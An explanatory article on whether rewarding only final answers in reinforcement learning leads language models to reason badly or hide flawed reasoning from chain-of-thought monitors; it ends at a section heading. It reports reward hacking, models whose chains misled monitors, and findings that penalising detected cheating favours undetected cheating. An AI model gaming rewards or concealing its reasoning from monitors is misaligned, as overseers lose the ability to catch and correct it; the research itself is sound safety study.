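# Whether Rewarding Only the Finished Response Teaches Language Models to Hide Flawed Reasoning

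## What is scored and what is left unscored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The model makes many attempts at a question, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually, the whole output gets a single score based on whether the final answer is right, and the reasoning itself is not graded.

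Rewarding only the finished response has made models far better at mathematics and programming, but it leaves flawed reasoning unpenalised when the answer is right. This matters outside mathematics too, because AI companies use automated monitors to search a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. The monitors only help if that reasoning shows what the model is doing, and it may now show less than it used to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's admission in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is considerably harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Rewards are only one possible cause. Press reports have pointed to the model's architecture, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

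### The text and the computation behind it

The small pieces are tokens, which are short words or parts of words. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The vocabulary often holds more than 50,000 tokens, according to Srivastava and Aggarwal's *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

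A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It comes before the final response, which is addressed to the user. The model generates both by the same process, and only formatting separates them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of how to train such a model. The company used a prompt telling the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

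Suppose q is the prompt, r₁ to r_T are the tokens of the chain, and a is the answer. The probability of the whole output is then a product, which Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, write in essentially this form:

P(chain, a | q) = P(r₁ | q) × P(r₂ | q, r₁) × … × P(a | q, r₁ … r_T)

The chain can influence the answer through the last factor, which is the probability of the answer given the tokens before it. The formula doesn't require this influence to be strong, so a network may give the same answer almost the same probability whatever the chain contains.

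A language model produces each token through an internal computation, in which numbers called activations pass through the layers of the network. The chain of thought is not a record of this computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains how the two are connected in the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so the model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and reading it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Shorter reasoning can take place entirely in the activations, without appearing in the text. How much reasoning a model can do this way varies by model. OpenAI reports that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought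 has grown greatly.

Even a good chain of thought leaves most things out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) treats a good chain as an abstraction that should give the key factors and steps behind an answer, because a full account of every influence would amount to transcribing the whole computation. People outside a company often read something even further removed from that computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the internal computation, the raw chain, the summary that some providers release in place of the raw chain, and the explanation that finally reaches the user. A summary can drop the raw chain's hesitations and corrections, or add coherence that the raw chain lacked.

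### Where the score comes from

A sequence-level reward is one number for a whole output, with no separate scores for its steps. An outcome reward is a sequence-level reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) describe a model that takes a query q, writes a chain c and then an output o, and receives a reward r(q, o). The reward function does not take c as an input, but the training update changes the probability of every token in both c and o, so training still shapes the unscored chain. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain to the model's activations, which training also shapes through their contribution to a well-rewarded answer, without grading them directly.

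The reward can come from a program, from human ratings or from a learned judge. When a program sets it, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program compares a mathematical answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against test cases. RLVR and outcome rewards overlap heavily, but Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that "outcome" refers to where the reward applies, while "verifiable" refers to how it is produced. A formal proof checker used as the verifier, for example, tests the argument itself.

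Human ratings suit questions with no stored answer. People compare two responses and pick the better one. They can't do this for every output in a long training run, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores each response. The difference between two scores predicts which response a rater would prefer. In practice, human ratings therefore mostly reach the model through a learned judge. Developers can also have another language model compare the responses instead of people. Srivastava and Aggarwal see a particular danger in this because they treat human error as random noise that averages out over many ratings, whereas a judge model's bias toward long or confident answers pushes training in the same direction every time. This somewhat understates the bias in human ratings, since raters also share tastes, but a consistent bias from either source would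 skew training.

DeepSeek's work shows how these sources combine. The company first trained a model, R1-Zero, on little more than an outcome reward. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside its tags. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned judges to score the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit such judges in long training runs, earning high scores without doing the task as intended (reward hacking). But R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added more parts to the reward.

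| Part of R1's reward | What it takes as input | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer, or the code the model wrote | Match with a known answer, or test cases |
| Format | Tags around the reasoning | Fixed rule |
| Helpfulness | Final response only | Reward model fitted to 66,000 pairs of responses, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
| Safety | Chain of thought and final response | Reward model fitted to responses with "safe" or "unsafe" labels |
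| Language consistency | Chain of thought | Share of words in the target language |

Two of these parts act directly on the chain of thought, which makes R1 a less pure case of outcome training than R1-Zero. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted. None of the five parts measures whether each step follows from the one before.

### One score per step

A process reward is meant to measure that by scoring the reasoning itself, step by step or as a whole. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that states something false or that the model would have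 to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. The team discarded about a fifth of the data as unreliable, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Checking the final answer only required comparing two whole numbers, and this difference in effort largely explains why one score per response is the norm.

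Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Such a solution is called a false positive solution. Uesato and colleagues cared about these solutions because a correct answer, unlike a wrong one, gives no warning of the bad steps behind it.

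Korbak and colleagues are hesitant to recommend that developers score the steps whenever they can. Under a pure outcome reward, the only pressure on the chain is to help reach a correct answer. Once developers score the chain, the model is also rewarded for making it look good. The scoring may improve the reasoning, or it may produce a chain that reveals less about how the model reached its answer.

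### Four solutions to one equation

The four outputs below all end with x = 1 and x = −2, the solutions of the equation (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4.

The sound solution multiplies out the brackets to get x² + x − 2 = 0, factors this as (x + 2)(x − 1) = 0, and finds the roots x = −2 and x = 1. The final response gives the same steps.

The lucky solution relies on the rule that if a product equals 4, one of its factors must equal 4. So x + 3 = 4, which gives x = 1, or 2 − x = 4, which gives x = −2. The rule holds only when the product is zero, but both answers are right. The final response repeats the rule openly.

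In the recalled solution, the equation and its roots were in the model's training data, and the network has the answer before it starts writing. It still writes out the multiplication and the factoring, and the text can be identical to the sound solution. Unlike in the sound solution, the model would have given the same answer without the steps.

The tidied solution uses the false rule in its chain of thought, as the lucky one does. But its final response reads "Expanding and solving the quadratic gives x = 1 and x = −2," even though the chain contains no expansion.

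Assume, generously, that every scorer does its job without error:

| Solution | Program that checks the answer | Judge with access to the final response only | Grader of each step in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Full marks | Full marks | Full marks |
| Lucky | Full marks | Low marks | Fails at the first step |
| Recalled | Full marks | Full marks | Full marks |
| Tidied | Full marks | Full marks | Fails at the first step |

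The answer check gives all four the same score. The judge scores the tidied solution above the lucky one, although the reasoning behind both is equally bad. The step grader catches the false rule wherever it appears in the chain but cannot detect recall, because the text contains no errors.

### Three questions for the evidence

Flawed steps clearly earn the reward on this equation, but it is an open question how often this happens and whether training makes it more or less common. There is a decent argument that training should make it less common, because the false rule would earn less reward than proper algebra over a varied set of equations. For equations of the form (x + a)(b − x) = c, the rule gives the right roots only when c is 0 or a + b equals c + 1. If the 4 were a 6, the rule would give 3 and −4, but the true roots would be 0 and −1. The argument is weaker when problems resemble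 one another, or when a guess has a fair chance of being right, as in multiple choice.

**Do the written steps still help to produce the answer?** Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which the activations must encode a step's content and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. Davies and Bearman describe several ways a chain can fall short. It may justify an answer that the network had already determined, as in the recalled solution. The network may need the extra computation that comes with writing tokens, even though the words do not reflect that computation. Or the chain may carry information in its choice or order of words that an ordinary reader would miss. Faithfulness does not depend on validity, so the lucky solution is perfectly faithful if the model did apply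 the false rule.

**Does training favour outputs that hide the flaw?** Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the written reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4. A confused or mistaken chain can still score 4, as the lucky solution would. Monitorability is a separate property that concerns what an observer can work out. Bürger and colleagues use an existing definition, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". That property may be why the model gave an answer, what steps it took, or whether the output is harmful.

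Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor, which can miss a flaw even when it is written out in the chain of thought. In one case from Li and colleagues, a model analysing a piece of code wrote in its chain of thought that null characters inside a text string would cause a memory overflow, which was false. A jury of three language models had the code and the reference answer but still judged the analysis correct, while two separate human reviews rejected it.

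Obfuscation goes further, removing evidence of a behaviour from the written reasoning while the behaviour continues. The tidied solution is not obfuscation, because anyone with access to the chain can still see the false rule. It would become obfuscation if further training removed the rule from the chain and the model went on using it. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain creates pressure towards obfuscation.

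Hiding, in this sense, is an effect on the text and doesn't require a model that wants to deceive anyone. If outputs that show the flaw score lower than outputs that don't, training makes them rarer, whatever the network represents about its readers, if anything. The reward need not even apply to the chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt told models to keep their responses under a word limit and then rewarded only the responses that exceeded it. By the end of training, all three models exceeded the limit every time, sometimes by a factor of three, while their chains mainly went on reasoning about how to stay within it. Across this task and two others, a monitor with access to the chain of thought flagged 18% of such outputs on average. This may not count as obfuscation in the strict sense, since the evidence may never have been in the chain, but a reader of those chains would still be misled.

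## How a single score changes every step of a response

Yan and Hewitt's models produced misleading chains of thought even though the reward never took those chains as input. The reward still affected the chains because the training rule applies one number to the whole output. A short calculation gives this rule and also shows when training will favour sound reasoning over a shortcut.

### From one reward to every token

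Let o be a whole output, consisting of the chain of thought and the final response, and let o₁ to o_T be its tokens. Let θ be the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. P_θ(o | q) is the probability that the network writes o in reply to the question q, and R(o) is the reward. In most work on RLVR, such as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), R(o) is 1 if the final answer matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

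Training tries to raise the expected reward, an objective that *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) sets out in general form. For a single question it is

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(o | q) × R(o)

where the sum runs over every output the network could write. To raise J, the software moves the parameters a little way along the gradient, ∇J, which is the direction in which J rises fastest. The answer check doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

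∇J = Σ R(o) × ∇P_θ(o | q)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible outputs. But calculus gives the identity ∇P = P × ∇log P, and putting that in turns the sum into an average over the outputs that the model itself writes:

∇J = Σ P_θ(o | q) × R(o) × ∇log P_θ(o | q)

The software can estimate the policy gradient by drawing a few outputs, scoring them, and averaging R(o) × ∇log P_θ(o | q) over the sample. In this field, "policy" means the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs.

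The probability of an output is a product with one factor per token, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So one sampled output contributes

R(o) × [∇log P_θ(o₁ | q) + ∇log P_θ(o₂ | q, o₁) + … + ∇log P_θ(o_T | q, o₁ … o_T₋₁)]

Each term in the brackets is the direction that makes one token more likely at its position. The same R(o) multiplies every term, whether the token belongs to a valid step, a false step or the final answer.

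With rewards of 0 and 1, this rule would reinforce right outputs and ignore wrong ones. Developers usually subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the average reward on the question. The difference, R(o) − b, is called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the output, and a negative one lowers it. Subtracting the baseline makes an estimate of the update from a small sample less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, which makes the average of ∇log P_θ(o | q) zero.

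Every token in a response has the same multiplier, the advantage A, but the size of the change also depends on how probable the token was. The network gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the sampled token had probability p, its raw score changes in proportion to A × (1 − p). That works out to 0.01A for a routine token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.8A for a more surprising one with a probability of 0.2. If a response reaches the right answer despite an unusual false step, training therefore reinforces that step much more strongly than the routine algebra around it.

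The rule doesn't identify which tokens earned the reward, so credit assignment happens only through averaging. If a phrase is equally common in right and wrong outputs, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while a phrase that is more common in right outputs becomes more likely over time. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the output, so its advantages can differ from token to token. However, that network still predicts the final reward, not whether a step is valid.

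### Comparing attempts at the same question

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network because it takes its baseline from other attempts at the same question. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the G attempts in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in attempt i gets the same A_i. Full versions of GRPO also limit how far one update can move a token's probability, and many add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Neither addition depends on whether the reasoning is valid.

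If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the group has no effect on the model. This holds for a group of eight right answers even if three of them used a false rule. Once a model gets a question right every time, an outcome reward on that question does nothing to correct flawed reasoning.

Now suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, and not all of them earn the same reward. Four attempts use a shortcut, an invalid rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The other four use a sound method, but some end with an arithmetic error. The table shows two possible results.

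| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut attempts with the right answer | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Sound attempts with the right answer | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mean reward | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of a right answer | +0.58 | +1 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.73 | −1 |
| Total for the shortcut attempts | +2.31 | −2 |
| Total for the sound attempts | −2.31 | +2 |

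In the first group, six of the eight answers are right, so a right answer scores only a little above average and a wrong one far below it. The four shortcuts gain 0.58 each, or 2.31 in total when summed before rounding. The two successful sound attempts also gain 0.58 each, but the two that slipped lose 1.73 each, so the four sound attempts lose 2.31 in total. The penalty for a slip applies to the whole attempt, including every valid line before the slip.

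In the second group the shortcut usually fails, and training moves the model towards sound reasoning. But the one lucky shortcut still gets an advantage of +1 on every token, the same as each successful sound attempt. This reinforces its bad reasoning, which is discouraged overall only because the three failures outweigh it.

### Which kind of reasoning gains

The two groups are instances of one formula. Let w be the share of attempts that reason soundly, and let p_s and p_f be the success rates of sound and flawed attempts in the group. Leaving out the tiny ε, the total advantage of the sound attempts is

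G × w × (1 − w) × (p_s − p_f) / σ

and the flawed attempts get the same total with the opposite sign. For the first group this is 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) / 0.433, or −2.31. The sign depends only on p_s − p_f. An outcome reward favours whichever kind of reasoning succeeds more often, and it is indifferent between kinds that succeed equally. Validity matters only through its effect on success.

The starting mix also matters because of the factor w × (1 − w), which is largest when the two kinds are equally common and shrinks towards zero when either is rare. If a model never tries the sound method on some question, that method's higher success rate can't help the model there.

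The actual change in behaviour can differ from the push these totals measure. All of a model's outputs come from the same parameters, so an update that makes one shortcut more likely can also change the model's answers to questions outside the group.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) reach the optimistic conclusion that rewarding only the final answer also encourages correct reasoning. They assume that a correct chain of thought is more likely than an incorrect one to lead to the right answer. If so, under GRPO, correct chains have a positive advantage on average and incorrect chains a negative one. They also tested this prediction by grading the chains of real models. The assumption is plausible for most mathematics, where a flawed derivation usually gives a wrong answer.

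But the theorem treats all incorrect chains as one class, so it allows one kind to become more common while the class shrinks. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound and give the right answer 70% of the time. A quarter use a shortcut that works 90% of the time, and the last quarter contain careless errors and are right 10% of the time. Incorrect chains succeed 50% of the time overall, less often than sound ones, so the theorem's assumption holds. The mean reward is 0.6. Sound attempts average 0.1 above it and shortcuts average 0.3 above it, so training would reinforce the shortcut more strongly than sound reasoning. Once the careless errors had mostly gone, the remaining incorrect chains would succeed more often than the correct ones, and the assumption would be false. How much this matters depends on how often the training problems allow a shortcut that good.

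### Traits that spread without being scored

The same arithmetic applies to any property of an output, including properties that do nothing to earn the reward. Soubki and colleagues call such a property a trait and derive how its average level changes in one training step. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. For a trait that a reader could identify from the text alone,

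change in the average trait level = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance on the right is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. It is the first term of the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. The second term accounts for traits that change between generations, and it is zero here because a text that contains a false rule contains it whichever version of the model wrote it. If the trait is "reasons soundly" and each output's probability grows in proportion to its advantage, the covariance reduces to the formula for two kinds of reasoning, apart from a constant factor.

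Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined how likely an answer was to earn the reward. They also gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward but was more common among good answers in some runs and among bad answers in others. The trait became more common in the first case and less common in the second, even though the reward function was the same in both, an effect they call hitchhiking.

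In their next experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a real but very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Except in one set of runs, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the four options, which gave the model a shortcut. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions, and changed the suggestion to see whether the answer changed with it.

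When the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. In the other runs, changing the suggestion made almost no difference. This is roughly what comparing success rates would predict. A suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random pick from four options, so following it can't beat even weak arithmetic. Following one that is right 50% of the time apparently can, at least for a model this small that had to reply with a single letter. Because the models wrote no reasoning, the experiment doesn't show whether a chain of thought would have mentioned the suggestion.

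The covariance matched the final change in this behaviour to within 0.033 on average, on a scale where 1 would mean following every suggestion. Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the equation can explain a change that has already happened but can't predict the effect of future updates.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features of a larger model's activations while training it on grade-school word problems. Features that correlated with right answers at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active. The team had frozen the layers up to the point of measurement, so training could not change how the model represented a given text there. The features' activity changed because the model was writing different texts.

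Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a more ambitious attempt to measure these pressures. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They object that the debate over why traits spread has so far consisted mostly of qualitative arguments. They want to find the particular pressures behind unwanted traits so that developers can address the cause in training as well as the symptom.

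### What this means for concealment

A program that checks only the answer gives the lucky and tidied solutions to the equation the same reward, even though the tidied one omits the false rule from its final response. If the formula compares openly flawed attempts with ones that hide the flaw, instead of sound attempts with flawed ones, the difference in success rates is zero. A pure outcome reward therefore creates no systematic pressure to hide a flaw. For the same reason, it creates no systematic pressure for the written steps to contribute to the answer, provided the model would do equally well without them.

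Rewarding only the finished response also creates no pressure against hiding flawed reasoning. A model that already writes tidy summaries of messy reasoning, perhaps because its training text was full of them, can keep doing so without losing reward. Chance can also favor hiding. If every response that hides a flaw in one small group happens to reach the right answer, and one that shows its flaw doesn't, training on that group rewards hiding. These chance effects cancel on average over many possible training runs, but they may not cancel in the one run that a developer carries out.

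Polish could also spread by hitchhiking on reliable reasoning. If a model writes its most polished responses when its method is most reliable, polish would be correlated with reward and become more common. Because the same parameters produce every response, polish could then spread to responses with bad reasoning behind them, even if nobody rewards concealment. This is an inference from the equation, and neither the simulation nor the arithmetic experiment tested for it.

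The result changes when the reward depends on whether a flaw is visible. If a monitor finds the open shortcuts and cuts their reward to 0 but misses the hidden ones, hidden shortcuts earn more on average, so the formula favours them. Penalising detected cheating can therefore teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

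### When outcome rewards can teach a sound method

Equal rewards don't guarantee that training ends with an even mix of methods. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a puzzle that a good and a bad method can both solve. The input lists arrows that form two separate chains of n points each, then gives a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point after another until it names the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is on the same chain as the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

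The good method follows the arrows one by one. A bad method mostly steps backwards, sometimes forwards and almost never across to the other chain. It can take any number of steps, but it nearly always reaches the right end, so both methods can earn almost the full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always solve the puzzle in a single step when the chains are long.

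They then prove that training on the final answer alone leads to the good method if enough of the examples are simple. If a fixed share c of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end, then after a training time at most proportional to n² / (c × ε²), each new point is the correct next one with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now any chosen small error rate. The skill carries over to longer walks than those in the simple examples. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with n.

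Averaging explains this too. An untrained model often jumps to some distant point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Almost every attempt at a long walk includes such a jump, so the reward is close to random and carries almost no information about whether stepping forwards was a good idea. Near the end of a chain, one or two forward steps finish the puzzle, so the reward does depend on them.

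The proof relies on many simplifications. It covers a one-layer Transformer with linear attention and uses exact average updates instead of sampled ones. Only one of the model's two sets of weights changes during training. The model must also start with a slight preference for forward over backward steps, so training amplifies an existing ability. Another condition excludes examples of middling difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think it is an artefact of the proof, and their experiments worked without it. They also found that the main results hold without most of the other simplifications.

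In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward for the right answer and the right format. After training only on problems at the hardest level, 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mix of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mix of levels 1 to 10 reached 91.6% with no problems as hard as those in the test. Progress from hard problems alone had levelled off, so the poor result wasn't due to stopping too early. Training only on very simple problems didn't work either.

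In a version of the task where the variables formed a single chain, another language model examined 100 of the model's correct solutions and judged that 98 followed the natural procedure of tracing the chain back to a known value and then calculating forwards. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can produce orderly written reasoning without anyone grading the steps. It is weaker evidence about flawed reasoning, because the task has no obvious false rule that works more often than doing the calculation. Simple problems give the reward enough information to teach a method, but in other subjects they may also be the problems on which guesses and false rules succeed most often.

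### Whether scoring steps would need less data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that scoring each step, rather than spreading one score over thousands of tokens, helps learning less than most people assume. They prove in their main theorem that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from step scores, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps in an attempt. The theorem does not cover computing time.

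The theorem assumes coverage, which means roughly that the training data must include enough of the situations a good model would encounter. The hard version of Ran-Milo and colleagues' puzzle shows how badly training can go when useful attempts are too rare for the reward to single them out. The polynomial factor can also be large in practice. If it were the square of the horizon, the theorem would still hold even though an attempt with 100 steps could need 10,000 times as much data from outcomes as from step scores. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two approaches in experiments probably comes from the algorithms and not from a basic shortage of information. That may be right in principle, but developers who have to use the existing algorithms would still face any such gap.

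For flawed reasoning, the theorem's more important limit is that it defines success as earning a high reward. It compares how much data each approach needs to learn to do this. An invalid derivation with the right answer also earns a high reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that outcome training would remove it.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, given a verifier or the ability to continue an attempt from any point, a developer can build an optimal step score from outcomes alone. The score for a step is its advantage, or how much higher the expected final reward is after that step than after the model's average step from the same point. This solves the problem of spreading credit over a long attempt, but it doesn't test whether a step is true. On (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4, the false rule leads almost directly to the right roots, so the score could rate it above a correct expansion that gives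 the model more chances to make a mistake.

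## How often right answers rest on flawed steps

Comparing success rates shows which kind of reasoning an outcome reward favours, but not how much flawed reasoning remains after training. To estimate that, researchers check the steps in responses with right answers. Their estimates of the share with a flaw range from about 3% to more than half, depending on the model, the difficulty of the problems and the strictness of the grader.

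### Equal scores, unequal reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One learned to imitate complete human solutions, a form of process feedback because it covers every step. The other wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% for the imitation model and 23.5% for the outcome-trained model. But among correctly answered problems, 11.4% of the imitation model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's.

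Two raters checked each solution, and they often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters marked lowers the rates to 4.8% and 7.9%. Counting errors that either rater marked raises the rates to 18.0% and 31.7%. The outcome-trained model has the higher rate either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

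These results don't establish that the outcome reward damaged the reasoning. When the team added outcome training to the imitation model, its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise. The model trained on outcomes alone may have reasoned worse mainly because it had seen only five worked solutions.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a second network to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched the human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but matched the actual outcomes only 77% of the time. They suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When the outcome-trained model learned from this network's scores instead of the answer check, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the network also picking the best of 96 attempts in both cases. The team warned that this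 might not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their satisfaction ratings.

### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in more detail in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model then made four attempts at each of 170 problems from four benchmarks, including AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to right answers, and four doctoral students checked the solutions and revised the list.

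| Kind of false positive | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0; the solution turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest triangle happens to be | 18 |
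| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |

The students labelled 152 of the model's 403 right answers, or 38%, as having flawed reasoning. That is a lot, but the six kinds of flaw are not equally serious. The most common, forgetting to check that x isn't zero, might lose a student one mark, while cancelling the sixes is nonsense. The 38% therefore overstates how often the model reached a right answer by pure luck.

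Some flawed solutions reach the right answer through remarkable luck, though. One problem gave a point's position after six rounds of a three-part movement and asked where it had started. The model counted each part as a full round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still correct because two rounds of this movement return any point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same position as undoing six.

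The gap grows when a model gets many attempts. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires Gemini to accept that attempt's reasoning. On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model's standard score kept rising with N, but its verified score began to level off at around 64 attempts. At 1,024 attempts, the verified score was only 26.7%, or about 8 of the 30 problems, while the standard score was 31.2 points higher.

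### Answers without working

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other false positives.

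Random guessing can't explain this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The competition problems were also hard for the model, which solved less than a fifth of them on a single try even with written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many answers from its original training text, and that it switched to a memorised answer when a derivation failed.

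That is plausible, but the link is only a correlation, and one of their examples is partial evidence against it. For a problem with the answer 809, the list included 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 808. The problem is to count the numbers up to 2024 that have a certain property, and 1012, 675 and 1350 are roughly a half, a third and two thirds of 2024. A model that produces such a list seems to be making rough estimates as well as recalling answers. Either would let it reach the answer without relying on the written derivation.

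### A hard test for the models of 2025

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of the time on 32 problems. They chose problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 tries, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model got one attempt, and people graded the results.

| Model | Right answers | Of these, flawed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 (14%) |
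| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

The percentages would be lower on ordinary problems, because the selection favoured problems where bad reasoning can still reach the correct answer. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote very short solutions, so some of its apparent flaws may be steps it left out of the response.

One problem is to count the pairs of positive numbers a and b that satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. A short proof shows that the left side is never smaller than the right and that they are equal only when a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared it the only one. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator, and o4-mini made a substitution error.

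### Rewarding the argument as well as the answer

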